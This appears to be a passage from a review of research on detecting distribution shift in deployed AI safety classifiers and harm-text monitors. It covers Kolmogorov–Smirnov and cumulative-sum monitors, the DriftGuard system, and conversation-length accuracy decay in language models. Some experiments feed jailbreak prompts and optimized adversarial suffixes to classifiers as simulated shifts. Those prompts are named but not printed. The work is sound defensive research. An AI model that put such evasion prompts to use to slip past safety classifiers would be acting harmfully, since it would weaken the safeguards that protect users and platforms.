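*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor on the scores of four classifiers. Two were small encoders, and two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, were built on large text-generating models. The five simulated shifts were paraphrases, mixed-language prompts, long texts, jailbreak prompts from public collections, and prompts with computer-optimized suffixes. With 20 random repetitions and two window sizes, this gave 4 · 5 · 20 · 2 = 800 combinations.

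Each run consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The first 100 or 200 scores served as the reference, and after each prompt the monitor measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between them and an equally large window of recent scores. To set the alarm threshold, Leong recorded the largest gap in each of 50 runs without a shift and took the 97th percentile. Every run also had a control stream of 500 harmless prompts.

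In 694 of the 800 combinations, or 86.8%, the monitor raised its first alarm after the shift began and stayed silent on the control stream. The other 106 had false alarms. In 68 of them the monitor raised an alarm before the shift, and in 45 it raised one on the control stream, including seven where it did both. It missed no shifts, since it eventually raised an alarm in every run. The table gives the average delay in prompts for two of the shifts.

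| Classifier | Alarm before the shift | Alarm on control stream | Delay, paraphrases | Delay, optimized suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (encoder) | 13% | 9.5% | 28 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation (encoder) | 8.5% | 2% | 35 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 (generator) | 5% | 3% | 70 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma (generator) | 7.5% | 8% | 86 | 28 |

These false-alarm rates apply to streams of only 500 prompts, and a monitor that runs longer is more likely to raise a false alarm. The control rates may also be too low, because the threshold was set partly using prompts from the control streams.

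Both generators reacted slowly to paraphrases and quickly to suffixes. DeBERTa showed the opposite pattern, but the other encoder, Text-Moderation, did not, so the type of classifier alone doesn't explain the delays. Leong also found that, across the four classifiers, those whose scores varied more on harmless prompts had longer delays, but this relationship largely disappeared among six versions of DeBERTa.

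### What the simulated shifts leave out

Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, while all the reference prompts were harmless. A classifier that recognizes harmful prompts gives them high scores, and 25 such scores in a window of 100 can create a gap of about 0.25 on their own. A quick alarm may therefore mean the classifier is working well. Leong states that the experiment measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

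A smaller test used 22 harmful prompts that DeBERTa had wrongly scored as safe. A monitor of DeBERTa's scores raised an alarm in only 2 of 40 runs, because the mistaken scores looked normal. A monitor of Llama Guard's scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs on the same prompts. A second classifier can therefore help, but 22 prompts are too few to estimate how often.

Some of the simulated shifts also differed from their descriptions. The model that wrote the paraphrases refused some requests, and its refusals made up an estimated 14% to 20% of the texts. The software cut every text after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in 200 of the 300 long prompts. The jailbreak prompts were not necessarily newer than the classifiers' training data, so they don't show how language changes over time.

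Real shifts may also affect only part of the traffic. In a simulation with a constant share of shifted prompts, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor detected the shift at least 80% of the time only when that share reached 20%. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations, did so at a share of 4%, but took about 930 prompts.

Ordinary traffic is more varied than the reference prompts. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similar traffic reduced it to 2.6%. The cumulative-sum test had a false-alarm rate of 6.6% in one run of this experiment and 100% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two. The experiment also excluded prompts that DeBERTa had wrongly scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative ones, although an operator would want to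 know about those mistakes.

Reweighting old examples after an alarm can also fail with embeddings. For three of the four classifiers, a simple model distinguished old embeddings from new ones so easily that every old example got the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to not reweighting. The model can separate the groups this easily partly because the embeddings have more dimensions than there are examples. For Text-Moderation, it reached 94% accuracy on its training data even when both groups came from the same prompts, but did little better than chance on data it hadn't been trained on.

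### Monitors for harm-related text

Prompts or comments that attack a particular group may make up a small part of a platform's text, so a test on all the text has little power to detect a change in them. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a test of overall wording with monitors of identity attacks, the model's uncertainty, its toxicity scores and the toxic comments it misses. It raises an alarm if any of these exceeds its threshold.

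They tested it on later online comments from the Civil Comments dataset and on DynaHate, which contains hate speech written to be difficult for classifiers. The table shows some of the monitors. The values for wording, uncertainty and toxicity scores are on different scales, so they can't be compared.

| Monitor | Needs human labels | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall wording | no | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
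| Share of identity attacks | yes | 0.5 points | +3.3 points, alarm | not available |
| Model's uncertainty | no | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.22, alarm |
| Average toxicity score | no | 0.03 | 0.00 | +0.14, alarm |
| Missed toxic comments, as a share of all comments | yes | 0.5 points | +1.2 points, alarm | +13.1 points, alarm |

Xin and colleagues conclude that a test of overall wording can miss changes that matter for safety. Their results support this, but on Civil Comments the only monitors that raised an alarm relied on human labels, either annotations of identity attacks or the correct toxicity labels. The experiment therefore supports labeling harm-related text, but it doesn't show that changes in such text can be detected without labels.

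For live use, they suggest substitutes such as delayed reviews, disagreement between models, and lists of high-risk words. A word list lets a platform test a small part of its traffic separately, but it will miss new code words until somebody adds them.

On DynaHate, the alarms about uncertainty and toxicity scores coincided with a large increase in missed toxic comments. However, the thresholds were chosen for this experiment and are not tied to a false-alarm rate. With a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.30, the test of overall wording would also have raised an alarm. The percentage of all comments that are toxic and missed also depends on how common toxic comments are. If a classifier always misses 15% of toxic comments, and these grow from 42% to 50% of all comments, that percentage rises by 1.2 points even though the classifier is no worse at finding them.

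### Alarms compared with wrong answers

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) compared alarms with the measured accuracy of language models' answers. The models answered 100 questions in a row on topics such as budgets and warehouse stock, and a program calculated the correct answer to each. Şenol monitored the models' replies rather than embeddings of the prompts, so the study doesn't show whether alarms about prompts predict worse answers.

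In one experiment, the models received an accurate summary of the current state with every question. The difficulty of the questions changed during 18 of each model's 30 conversations, and accuracy fell when the questions became harder. One unlabeled signal was coherence, which measures whether successive steps of the model's reasoning contradict each other. For Llama-3 70B, a rule based on coherence raised an alarm in 11 of the 18 conversations with a change and in 6 of the 12 without one. For Gemma 3 12B, the figures were 16 of 18 and 3 of 12.

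In another experiment, the models received the whole conversation instead of a summary. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, but when Şenol repeated each question, the similarity of the model's replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has lost track of the stock in a warehouse can keep reasoning from the same wrong number, so its replies can agree with one another and still be wrong. The growing conversation caused the decline, which occurred even when the questions didn't become harder. None of the tested models was among the strongest available, and even the harder questions were too easy to test a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B.

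Checking the answers in a single conversation can also reliably detect only large drops in accuracy. Şenol calculates that if a model is normally right 80% of the time, a test on 20 checked answers with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a drop only if it is at least 24 percentage points. Pooling 20 checked answers from each of 18 conversations reduces that minimum to about 5 points.
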